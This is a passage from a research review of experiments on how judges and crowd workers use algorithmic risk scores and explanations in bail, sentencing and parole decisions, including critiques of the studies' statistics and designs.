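Judges may also be mistaken about how well they understand a tool. Eight in ten of the Virginia judges called themselves familiar or very familiar with their instrument, but the survey did not test their understanding. In Pennsylvania, misconceptions emerged only during long conversations. In the study by Yacoby and colleagues, the judge who misread a new-arrest score used the PSA at work.

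Judges' accounts of their own independence may also be unreliable. Seven of the 15 judges in Pruss's study thought they sentenced better than other judges. Nine said, without being asked, that judges don't like being told what to do, but all nine excluded themselves from that description.

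## Tests with sitting judges

Judges may not know how much a score influences them, so researchers have also given judges cases to decide and observed how they used different kinds of information. Yacoby and colleagues ran the most direct test of an explanation tool, showing counterfactual explanations to eight American state judges. Most other experiments with judges vary the risk information itself, for example by leaving out the score or giving a label with no percentage.

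### Eight judges thinking aloud

The eight judges came from two states, one in the Mountain region and one in the Southwest, and had been judges for 3 to 26.5 years. They already used the PSA at work, so only the explanations were new to them. Yacoby and colleagues adapted the cases from a sample of 500 in an Iowa county, kept only men facing nonviolent charges, and made up the names, races and birth dates. Each judge spent about an hour on Zoom, thinking aloud, and completed 4.4 cases on average.

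In each case the judge read the charge, the nine factors, the scores and the recommendation, which was on a scale from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). The judge chose a letter for the defendant, saw the explanation, and then chose again.

The judges learned to read the display using the example of a fictional defendant, Jay McGrath. Police arrest McGrath for public intoxication in September 2019, a month after his 23rd birthday. He has a misdemeanor conviction and a past sentence of incarceration. He has missed court at least twice in the past two years, and at least once before that. The recommendation is D, a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. The explanation lists four changes, each of which would alter the recommendation on its own. Those that would make it less restrictive are in one red box, and those that would make it more restrictive are in another.

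| Change to McGrath's record | Missed-court score | New-arrest score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | D: meeting every two weeks |
| Only one missed court date in the past two years | 4 | 3 | B: one phone call a month |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | 5 | 3 | C: one meeting a month |
| Age 21 or 22 | 5 | 5 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending | 6 | 5 | F: no release |

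The explanation gave only the changes and the letters. The scores in the table come from applying the PSA's published points to McGrath's record.

An explanation could be useful in a case like this. If police had arrested McGrath five weeks earlier, he would have been 22, and the tool would have recommended electronic monitoring or home detention. A judge who noticed that such a small difference in age changed the recommendation might reasonably trust it less. But the explanation doesn't show whether D is too lenient for a man of 23 or E too strict for a man of 22, so it is harder to say what the judge should do instead.

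### Hypothetical changes mistaken for facts

All eight judges at first mistook hypothetical changes to the defendant's record for real ones. One judge, looking at a change from two missed court dates to one, said "I see that he's only got one failure to appear". The same judge wanted to know what a hypothetical pending charge was for.

Having two boxes made the confusion worse because the same defendant seemed to have become both less and more risky. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Another gave up and declared an impasse.

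These judges had passed a three-question comprehension check minutes earlier. One question was whether the tool would rate McGrath as less risky if he had missed court only once in the past two years. All eight eventually answered every question correctly, though half needed a second try at one of them. But someone who mistook the hypothetical change for a fact could answer such a question just as well, so the check could not detect that mistake.

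When the researchers pointed out that the changes were hypothetical, the judges went back to their original decisions. One said the defendant was the same person, so the decision should be the same. Another felt even more convinced that the first decision was right. A third realized that some earlier answers were based on the misreading and needed correcting.

In the study by Yacoby and colleagues, judges changed their answers because of hypothetical facts until someone corrected them. The study's conclusion that the explanations did not alter judges' decisions is therefore true only of decisions made after the correction. In a courtroom, no researcher would be there to explain the display. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained someone over a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

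The researchers gave the first four judges little advice on how to use the explanations, because they did not want to steer them. For the other four, they added a live presentation with suggestions. For instance, a judge who thought there was a good excuse for a missed court date could look up what the tool would recommend without the missed date. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea back, and they grasped it faster than the first group. But when they got to the cases, they still mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones, and after that they still ignored the explanations.

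### The judge who saw a use for them

One judge did describe two situations in which an explanation might matter. The first was a very large jump, such as from B to E because of a single factor. The judge would then wonder why the PSA was so sensitive and ask somebody to explain it. Yacoby and colleagues had hoped for this kind of skepticism. But the judge also said such a jump would raise the concern that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". A jump of that size is a reason to doubt the recommendation, but not to think it too lenient. If other judges reacted the same way, explanations that exposed a weakness in the tool could lead to harsher conditions.

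In the second situation, a defendant missed a court date long ago but has since been through treatment and turned their life around. The judge could look up the recommendation for someone without the missed date and use that as a guide. The judge thought this would work in a hearing, where the lawyers could supply the background, but not when deciding on paper.

The study used only paper cases, with no lawyers to question, so it could not test this use. It suggests that judges might do better if they could ask the tool about one specific change rather than receive a list. That design seems promising because a judge who has just heard about the treatment already has a reason to ask the question and is unlikely to mistake the answer for a new fact.

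### Whether legal training was the cause

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training, rather than a lack of statistical training, explains both the confusion and the indifference. Law students learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted more carefully, which means imagining the same person acting differently. The explanations required judges to imagine changes to the person's past, which the defendant could no longer do anything about, and judges are not used to reasoning that way.

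The judges' remarks fit this account fairly well. One said that it would be relevant "if the person's different", and several kept returning to the actual defendant. Statistics does not seem to have been the main obstacle, at least for the judge who asked about the "underlying math". But one of the paper's examples counts against the account. In an employment discrimination case, a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of another race or gender. Judges are used to this hypothetical, even though it changes the person and keeps everything else the same, much as the explanations did.

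The difference may be in what the judge has to decide. In a discrimination case, the judge is reviewing the manager's decision, so it makes sense to ask how the manager would have treated somebody else. A judge in a bail hearing has to decide about the defendant and isn't asked to rule on the PSA. If so, a judge might make good use of the same explanations when hearing a legal challenge to the tool.

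At least three other causes are possible, and each would need its own experiment.

| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Legal training | Give the same display to people with as much education but no legal training. They should make the mistake less often. |
| The judge has already announced a decision | Show some judges the explanation before they decide. They should use it more. |
| The display is unclear | Reword it, or let judges ask about one change at a time. Fewer should take the change for a fact. |
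| The information has no bearing on the decision | Include cases with a doubtful fact that the judge can check. Judges should use the explanation in those cases and ignore it in the rest. |

The confusion and the indifference may have different causes. An unclear display could easily account for the confusion. Judges were asked on screen to decide again "given this additional information", and they may have taken the changes as new facts because judges who reconsider a decision have usually just heard something new. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the second group's screens also described the changes as hypothetical, in bold type.

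Attachment to the first decision looks less likely, because the judges readily changed their answers when they thought the facts had changed. But the study does not rule out attachment, because it is easier to change an answer over a new fact than to admit that the first answer was poor.

The best explanation for why the judges ignored what they had understood is that they considered it irrelevant to their decisions. Most said that they decided mainly on the charge and the defendant's record. One never looked at the PSA's recommendations in court and thought the tool "totally not valid" for domestic violence, and explaining a recommendation would give such a judge no reason to reconsider a decision.

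Other judges did rely on the recommendations. One accepted them at the extremes of the scale, and another followed them in close cases for consistency. A third deferred even when the conditions seemed too demanding, believing that the PSA's trainers had asked for this. One of the researchers had attended the training and remembered the trainers saying only that judges kept their discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. Although these judges had a reason to care how the recommendations were produced, they too ignored the explanations.

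### What eight judges can show

The study is stronger evidence that the misreading is common than that the explanations are useless. If half of all judges were prone to the mistake, all eight judges in a random sample would make it about 0.4% of the time. If 30% of judges would change some decisions after seeing such explanations, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. The study's sample was not random, however, because the researchers approached some judges directly and found others through them.

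The study also did not measure accuracy. The defendants were synthetic, so nobody could check whether they came back to court, and the researchers did not plant errors for the judges to find. We therefore can't tell whether the judges were right to ignore the explanations. If the original decisions were good, ignoring a list of hypothetical changes did no harm. We also can't tell whether explanations would help judges reject more of the wrong recommendations.

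The cases were also tidier than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory studies give participants only information that is relevant to risk and consistent across cases. An explanation that picks out the important facts might be more useful to a judge with a long, disorganized file, though a judge with that much to read might also skip it.

Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough training might have changed the result. A much larger experiment with a different technology provides some evidence that training can affect how judges use a tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on a language model and Pakistani law, and training designed for it. Another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the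 general course.

Judges who took the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also used it differently, with more requests to improve or summarize text and fewer open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly.

So training can teach judges which tasks to give a tool. It is less clear whether training can teach them to read an explanation, because none of the groups had an explanation tool. Appeals are also a weak test of oversight, because a judge could accept a false answer without anyone appealing.

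### Showing the points behind a score

An older experiment comes closer to testing feature attribution. For *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (2016), Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues surveyed 200 people who worked in the courts of four counties. Of these, 24 were judges, and most of the others were probation officers, prosecutors and public defenders.

Each participant read summaries of six real cases and estimated each offender's chance of being rearrested within three years. They then saw the offender's score on a scale from 0 to 14 and made a second estimate. Some saw only the total score. Some also saw the points for each factor that had raised the score, and others saw the actual and possible points for all eight factors. Everyone saw the rearrest rate for each score, in a table or a graph.

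Participants changed 45% of their estimates after seeing the score, and in the four cases where the average moved significantly, it moved toward the published rate. Final estimates were much the same, with no significant difference, whether participants saw the points for all eight factors or only the total.

Yet participants preferred the full breakdown. When they ranked the six formats, with 6 as the best, the full breakdown with a graph averaged 4.88 and the total with a graph averaged 2.68. They also rated the full breakdown easier to understand. A survey that asked only about preferences would have made the breakdown look successful.

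Ruback and colleagues caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and they give no separate results for the judges. The breakdown might also have had no effect because the case summaries already contained the facts behind the score, such as age and prior record, so the points gave participants little new information.

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had helped to run the experiment, but the form it later adopted leaves out even the total.

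### What "high risk" means to a judge

Many risk reports describe the defendant with a label instead of a number. *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) asked 309 juvenile court staff in 26 states what such labels meant to them. About 15% were judges or magistrates, and most of the rest were probation officers. The table gives the judges' average estimates for a young person with each label.

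| Label | Chance of another crime | Chance of a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 8% |
| Moderate | 33% | 19% |
| High | 56% | 38% |
| Very high | 70% | 50% |

Average risk estimates rose with the rating, but individual estimates varied widely. When judges and probation staff read about a 15-year-old with a "low" rating, their estimates ranged from 0% to 50%, and for a "high" rating they ranged from 0% to about 80%. Two judges who agree that a defendant is high risk may therefore have quite different levels of risk in mind.

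McPhee and colleagues had no actual reoffending rates for the categories, so it is hard to know how far off these estimates were. They suspect that many participants guessed too high, especially about violence.

Participants who thought the boy more likely to commit another crime were also more willing to send him to a residential facility, although the label had no significant direct effect on that choice. Some people may not take in the label at all. The researchers excluded 221 other people who failed at least one attention check, and 123 of them failed the question about the boy's risk level.

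Some staff seem not to know what their own reports contain. Thirty-three participants said their local tool gave a percentage, but more than half of them worked in states whose tools do not give one.

Printing the percentage next to the label would remove some of this guesswork, but people do not simply adopt a number they are shown. In one of the drug cases in the Pennsylvania experiment, participants first put the chance of rearrest at 64% on average. After seeing that the rate for people with the same score was 26%, they lowered their estimate only to 50%, about a third of the way to that rate. Some may have had good reasons to think this offender riskier than others with the same score.

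How the number is phrased can matter too. Ruback and colleagues cite research by Scurich and John in which people were more willing to commit someone to an institution after reading that the person was 26% likely to be violent than after reading the equivalent statement that the person was 74% likely to be nonviolent. The Calaveras grid uses the more reassuring form, the chance of staying free of arrest. A judge there might react differently if it showed the chance of arrest instead.

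Labels can influence perceptions of risk more than numbers do, at least among lay people. In *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, participants rated a high-scoring offender as riskier than a low-scoring one when the report used labels, but not when it gave the rate of reoffending. This could be a reason to use labels if people tend to ignore the score, or to avoid them if people's fears are exaggerated.

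A tool's risk rating seems to affect some of judges' decisions but not others. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, gave 139 judges a case about an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft. Some read only a description with few or many risk factors, while others also read that a tool had rated the adolescent low or high risk. The rating did not significantly change where judges wanted to place the adolescent, or how blameworthy or treatable they thought he was. For the high-risk adolescent, however, judges who saw the rating chose more intensive programs, and their choices were more consistent. Only about 7% of the judges invited gave usable answers, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in such tools.

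A newer experiment, described in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested whether it helps to show uncertainty by giving 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense attorneys either a single probability, such as 40%, or a range. Rodriguez's *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the range changed neither their view of the risk nor their release decisions. On this evidence, a range would not make judges more cautious about the score, though it is more honest than a single figure.

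### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

Risk information can also change how judges see facts they already have. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested this on 340 judges with sentencing experience. Every judge sentenced a man for the same drug offense. In some versions of the case he was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men.

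*The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, Palo Alto University's summary of the experiment, gives the chance of a jail or prison sentence in each version.

| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without the risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With the risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same risk assessment information made incarceration about 15 percentage points more likely for the poorer man and 15 points less likely for the richer one. Skeem and colleagues think judges first treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and the risk assessment then turned their attention to future crime, which poverty seemed to make more likely. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the sentences alone what the judges were thinking.

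The effect may be smaller in practice. The researchers chose a borderline case, in which either probation or incarceration would have been reasonable, and they expect any one fact to have less influence in a real hearing. They also tested only a drug offense and a fairly high level of risk.

The experiment did not include an explanation tool, and an explanation could change the result in either direction. If the explanation made clear that the score already counted education and employment, a judge might avoid counting them again. But a list of risk factors would also draw more attention to risk, which may be what hurt the poorer defendant. Tests of explanations on judges should therefore also vary the defendant's background. Yacoby and colleagues included pairs of defendants who differed only in name and race, but eight judges are far too few to reveal a difference.

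### Explanations in the form of arguments

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) proposes that a system present its reasons as arguments and counterarguments, so that a judge or lawyer can challenge them one by one. This could help if judges struggle with explanations that don't resemble legal reasoning.

The simplest version, devised by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable if other accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. Prajescu and Confalonieri illustrate this with a driver who hits a pedestrian. The letters show which side makes each argument.

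| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| P1: The driver is at fault | D1 |
| P2: The pedestrian is a child who does not understand traffic rules | D2 |
| P3: The driver had time to stop | D3 |
| P4: The driver was distracted | D4 |
| P5: The driver was speeding | D1 |
| D1: The pedestrian is at fault | P1 |
| D2: The pedestrian crossed on a red light | P1 |
| D3: The pedestrian ran out unpredictably | P1 |
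| D4: The driver reacted as well as possible | P3 and P4 |

Nothing attacks P2 or P5, so we accept both, and they defeat D2 and D1. The rest depends on P4 and D4, which attack each other. If the driver was distracted, we reject D4 and accept P3, which defeats D3. No argument against P1 is then left, so the driver is at fault. If the driver reacted as well as possible, we reject P3, accept D3 and therefore reject P1, so neither side has established its main claim.

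Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the pedestrian wins because that side has the larger set of acceptable arguments. This seems to be a mistake. Under Dung's rules, a set is "preferred" if adding any further argument would break the rules, regardless of its size compared with other sets. Both outcomes above meet that test, so the method does not pick a winner. It does identify the question that decides the case, which is whether the driver was distracted, and that is arguably more useful to a judge than a verdict.

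A similar display might have made the McGrath example easier to follow. The tool's argument would be that McGrath needs a meeting every two weeks because he has missed at least two recent court dates. Suppose he had missed exactly two, and his lawyer replied that he was in the hospital for one of them. If the judge accepted this, the display could also show that the recommendation for a single missed date is B. The judge would get the same information as from the counterfactual explanation, but as the consequence of a claim somebody had actually made.

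Arguments also have drawbacks. Somebody has to write them in a form that a computer can process, which is laborious even for a small case. Keeping them faithful to the algorithm would be easy for the PSA but, as with other explanations, much harder for a complex model. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the purpose of an argument as persuasion, but persuading judges to follow a wrong recommendation would increase overreliance, and the familiar legal form might make this more likely.

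Nobody appears to have tested such explanations on sitting judges. Prajescu and Confalonieri use invented disputes as examples and leave studies with legal professionals to future work.

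## Experiments with non-judges who predict reoffending

The tests on judges provide little evidence about accuracy because most of the defendants were invented. Researchers who want to measure accuracy usually recruit people online. They take the records of real defendants, ask participants to predict what each defendant went on to do, and compare the predictions with what happened.

### Where the design comes from

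The usual version of this experiment comes from *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). Green and Chen trained a model on the records of felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. The model used five facts about each defendant, such as age and prior convictions, and its AUC of 0.67 was similar to that of real pretrial instruments. They hired 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each had missed court or been arrested again. Some participants also saw the model's estimate.

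Every answer earned a score, which also determined the participant's bonus:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest, and 0 otherwise. If the defendant did neither, a participant earns 1 for an estimate of 0%, 0.75 for an estimate of 50%, and nothing for an estimate of 100%.

Participants who saw only the profiles averaged 0.756, and those who also saw the model's estimates averaged 0.786. The model alone scored 0.807, so people improved with its advice but would have done better by copying it. Only about a quarter of those who saw the estimates beat the model on their own 25 cases. More confident participants tended to do worse, and people's opinions of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

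Participants also used the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model's estimate was higher than their own unaided guess, they moved 68% of the way toward it for black defendants and 54% of the way for white ones. Green and Chen think part of the difference came from double counting. Participants reacted to prior convictions, which the model had already taken into account and which were more common among the black defendants.

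In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether an explanation would help by assigning 1,156 people to six versions of the pretrial task. Each person assessed 40 defendants. One version added a list of the facts that had noticeably raised or lowered the estimate, a simple feature attribution. The list did not improve predictions.

Two other changes did make a difference. Some participants had to make their own prediction before seeing the model's, and could then revise it. They averaged 0.782, against 0.774 for those who saw the estimate from the start, and the racial difference in how far a higher estimate shifted their predictions was about four-fifths smaller. Other participants learned after each answer what the defendant had actually done. Their average fell to 0.751, about the same as for people with no model. After the first case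 they gave many more answers of 0% or 100%, apparently because the feedback was always a yes or a no.

### What the gain measures

To compare displays, Green and Chen calculate a "gain" for each one:

gain = (S_t − S_B) / (S_R − S_B)

Here S_t is the average score of people with the display, S_B is the average score of people with no model, and S_R is the model's own score. A gain of 0 means the display did not change accuracy, and a gain of 1 means people did as well as the model. In this experiment, the gain was 0.46 with the bare estimate and 0.60 when people predicted first.

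The gain is a poor measure of oversight, because anyone who copies the model every time gets a gain of 1. Participants also matched the model most often when using the displays with the best scores. A display could therefore raise the gain just by making people defer to the model more.

The scores are also lower than they look. Of the defendants in this experiment, 32.3% missed court or had a new arrest. Someone who answered 30% for every defendant, without reading any profiles, would have averaged

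1 − (0.323 × 0.7² + 0.677 × 0.3²) = 0.781

That score beats that of the people who saw the model's estimate and practically equals the best group's. The paper does not make this comparison. Participants seem to have lost much of their score by predicting values too far from the average. If so, telling them the average might have helped as much as any of the displays.

### Four explanations against a bare score

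Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) ran the most detailed test of explanations with this design in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*. They trained a model on data that the news organization ProPublica published about COMPAS, using age, criminal history and the current charge. The model had an AUC of 0.68. After excluding people who were inattentive or gave incomplete answers, they had 559 Mechanical Turk participants, who each made 30 predictions on a scale from 0 to 10.

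There were six conditions. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw the model's score. The other four groups saw the profile, the score and one of these explanations:

- A complete feature attribution listed all the facts that pushed the score above or below the average, in order of importance.
- A selective attribution gave only the most important fact in each direction.
- Varied counterfactuals described three altered versions of the defendant that the model would have put on the other side of the line between high risk and the rest. Any of the six facts could change.
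- Selective counterfactuals did the same but could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

| What participants saw besides the profile | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and complete attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

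All five groups did better than people given only the profile but worse than the model, which scored 0.80. No explanation improved significantly on the score alone. The gains were slightly smaller with explanations, but the differences are too small for me to conclude that explanations do harm.

Judging from the gains, participants who saw only the profile averaged about 0.71. Answering 5 every time would have earned 0.75, whatever the defendants did, so these participants did worse than someone who ignored the profiles. The question's wording may partly explain this. It asked about crimes before trial, while the ProPublica data follow people for longer, so anyone who took it literally would have guessed too low. Seeing the model's score brought participants only about up to the level of a constant answer, and explanations did not improve their results further.

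Participants nevertheless thought the explanations moderately useful on average. Those who found them more useful did not predict any better.

### When the model was wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues did find one benefit of explanations when they looked separately at the model's errors, cases in which it had rated someone high risk who did not reoffend or had not rated someone high risk who did. In these cases, people shown varied counterfactuals predicted significantly better than people shown only the score. None of the other three explanations had this effect.

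Improving on the model where it is wrong is close to what human oversight requires. But if participants did this without doing better overall, they presumably did somewhat worse where the model was right. That would happen if the counterfactuals made them more skeptical of every score rather than better at spotting the wrong ones.

The finding could also be luck. Even if none of the four explanations had any effect, there is a chance of up to about 19% that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues take the finding to suggest that some explanations could disguise inaccurate predictions. That worry is reasonable, but the finding does not seem to support it.

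Some participants' comments suggest how a counterfactual might expose a mistake. One person noticed that the algorithm "would give a lower score if the defendant had more juvenile misdemeanor charges". If the model did this, that is a good reason to distrust it, and neither the score alone nor an ordinary attribution would have shown it as clearly. Another participant lowered the prediction whenever the defendant's age was close to the point where the model's output would change. Others ignored the counterfactuals because the altered defendants had implausibly long records or strange charges, or because the display did not show why the model produced its prediction.

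These comments also suggest that at least some people without legal training understood that the changes were hypothetical, unlike the eight judges who saw similar displays. But the researchers did not test whether participants understood this, so we don't know how many misread the displays.

After the task, participants rated how accurate and how fair they thought the model was. Each had seen a different set of 30 defendants, so the model had been more accurate for some participants than for others. Ratings of accuracy followed the accuracy people had experienced only in the group with varied counterfactuals. The measure of fairness was how much more often the model wrongly rated black defendants as high risk than it did white defendants, and ratings of fairness followed this measure only in the group with the complete attribution.

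So people may learn different things about a model from the two explanations, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining them. However, these were the only two successes in ten tests, and participants made little use of what they learned. Every group, including those who saw only the score, gave more weight to the model when it was more accurate, but no group gave it less weight when it was less fair.

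The results on race differ from those of Green and Chen. Participants lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones, and the difference was largest with varied counterfactuals. One participant explained that the algorithm had probably absorbed some racism, so it made sense to lower its scores for African Americans. Apparently, the same kind of display can lead to opposite biases, depending on what people have already heard about algorithms.

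### Showing people the AI's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a display that tells people whether a model is biased. The participants were 48 Americans, divided equally among black men, black women, white men and white women. They read profiles with photographs and decided whether to grant parole. In varying order, each person decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. A line on the chart marked how biased the AI was and against whom, and bars showed how much each fact contributed.

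The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts. They made the recommendations right exactly half the time for every group and chose the amount of bias shown in the charts at random. They also reassigned race and sex among the profiles so that neither was related to criminal history. This gave them close control over what participants saw, but it left the charts with no information about which recommendations to reject.

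Accuracy hardly changed. Participants were right in 60.2% of cases without AI, 59.4% with the recommendation and 59.8% with the chart. They agreed with the AI slightly less often when they saw the chart, but the difference was not significant. They found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, compared with 73 for the recommendation alone and 76 for no AI. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60%.

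Daish and colleagues' main finding is about fairness. They calculated each participant's accuracy on black and on white candidates and took the absolute difference, which doesn't show which group was judged more accurately. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between men and women fell in much the same way. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the chart greatly improved fairness.

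### A gap that shrinks by itself

But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and an absolute gap gets smaller with more decisions even if nobody is biased. Two fair coins, for example, often differ a lot in their share of heads after four tosses each, but seldom after a thousand.

The size of this effect is easy to work out, although the calculation below is not in the paper. Suppose a participant has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, black or white. When working alone, this person decides on four candidates from each group. The number of correct answers in the two groups will be

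- equal 28.0% of the time
- different by one 44.2% of the time
- different by two 21.3% of the time
- different by three 5.8% of the time
- different by four 0.7% of the time.

The average difference is 0.442 × 1 + 0.213 × 2 + 0.058 × 3 + 0.007 × 4, or about 1.07 answers out of four. So an unbiased person would have an average gap of about 27 percentage points. The same calculation for 8 and 16 candidates per group gives the other values in the table.

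| Condition | Candidates per group | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap, ethnicity | Reported gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone would therefore produce an improvement about as large as the one reported. Most of the reported gaps are slightly smaller than the chance figures. This is to be expected, because some cases are easier than others and each group had the same mix of people who reoffended and people who did not, which both reduce the variation due to chance below the calculated level.

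The results for men and women also suggest that the number of decisions, rather than the chart, reduced the ethnic gap. The chart was only about ethnic bias, and the researchers never told participants that the AI might treat men and women differently. If the chart had worked by making people aware of a bias, the ethnic gap should have fallen more than the gap between the sexes, but the two fell by similar amounts.

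Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation with artificial data to check whether the unequal numbers mattered, and they report no significant effect. They give few details, so it is hard to say why their result differs so much from the one above. The simulation may have used gaps with a plus or minus sign, which average out to zero however many decisions people make. The team switched to absolute gaps after pilot studies because opposite biases were canceling each other out.

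They also report that the chart made denials of parole more accurate, raising the share that went to people who reoffended from 45%, when participants worked alone, to 63%. The 45% figure is odd because half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, which is possible only if at least 55% of all their denials were correct. The share is undefined for a participant who denied nobody, and if the researchers counted these cases as zero, the average would be too low, most of all in the condition with the fewest decisions. This improvement may therefore have the same cause as the others.

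The chart may still reduce bias, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it does. The researchers could check by drawing eight decisions from each condition, with the same mix of candidates, and recalculating the gaps.

### Lay people and professionals in Catalonia

All of these participants were lay people, and professionals may behave differently. An experiment in Catalonia gives some idea of the difference, although it did not test explanations. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that Catalan prisons have used an instrument called RisCanvi for more than 15 years and that inmates are supposed to be assessed every six months.

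Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, built a machine-learned version of RisCanvi from the same 23 facts that RisCanvi uses to predict violent reoffending. They recruited 541 members of the public online, as well as 68 students and professionals, 25 in data science and 43 in fields such as criminology, psychology and social work. Some of the professionals used RisCanvi at work. Participants judged 11 cases, and all but the control groups then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their own.

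People in every group tended to predict better after seeing the algorithm's answer. The specialists' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Most of the specialists were already more accurate than the public before seeing it, by 0.02 to 0.09, but a later group of 14 professionals was not. Each person had 11 cases and the groups were small, so the differences are rough, and many were not statistically significant. Data scientists and prison specialists had similar accuracy at first, so knowing about statistics seems to have helped about as much as knowing about prisoners.

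The groups differed more in how they used the algorithm. Prison specialists revised their predictions in 37% of cases, the public in 26% and data scientists in 13%. Some of the specialists worked with RisCanvi and may have trusted it already, which might explain why they revised the most even though experts often take less advice than novices. Specialists were also slightly less confident than the public. They gave more weight to things that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, while the others more often chose fixed facts such as a history of violence.

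If these differences are typical, lay people are a tolerable substitute for professionals in studies of how accurately people predict from a list of facts, but a worse one in studies of how readily people follow an algorithm. The second question matters more for oversight.

### What crowd workers can and cannot stand in for

Crowd workers are useful for comparing displays because researchers can recruit hundreds of them and assign the displays at random, which is rarely possible with judges. If most crowd workers misread a chart, or predict no better with it, its designers have a problem to fix before they show it to a court. Predicting before seeing the score is worth testing with judges, because it helped people assess loans as well as defendants and would require little of a court.

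Results depend on the set-up. In an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had told participants the true outcome after every answer, and according to Portela and colleagues, without this feedback people did worse than the algorithm. In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback made people less accurate. The type of answer may explain the difference. Habitually answering 0% or 100% lowers the score when it depends on the exact percentage, but does no harm when the only choices are yes and no.

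The larger problem is that participants in these experiments had almost no information that the model lacked. In the American prediction experiments, they saw the facts the model had used, plus race and gender. They could not discover a mistaken conviction, hear from a frightened victim or ask a lawyer to explain a missed court date. They could beat the model only by weighing the same few facts better than it did, and people are rarely good at that. The failure of explanations here is therefore good evidence that they don't make people better at weighing facts, but much weaker evidence about whether they would help a judge who has other information.

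Crowd workers also have different reasons to be careful than judges do. They earn a few cents more for a good prediction and never have to defend it, whereas a judge may be criticized in the newspapers for a decision. The tasks are short, so they do not show how people treat an algorithm after using it for years. Judges may also be less willing to take advice. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical instrument could predict risk better than they could.

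Predicting is only part of a judge's job. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that many government decisions have to balance risk against other goals, so better predictions may not lead to better decisions. A judge who becomes more attentive to risk may give less weight to a defendant's liberty. Daish and colleagues asked participants to make parole decisions, which is closer to what courts and parole boards do, but they still counted a denial as correct whenever the person later reoffended, however minor the offense. A judge might reasonably release someone with a 40% chance of a new arrest for shoplifting, but would lose points in experiments like these if the arrest took place.

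## Experiments on explanations in other decisions

In experiments in medicine, business and other fields, participants had more to check an explanation against than the crowd workers did, such as a photograph or a full application. Some participants were professionals. Several research teams looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, which matter most for human oversight.

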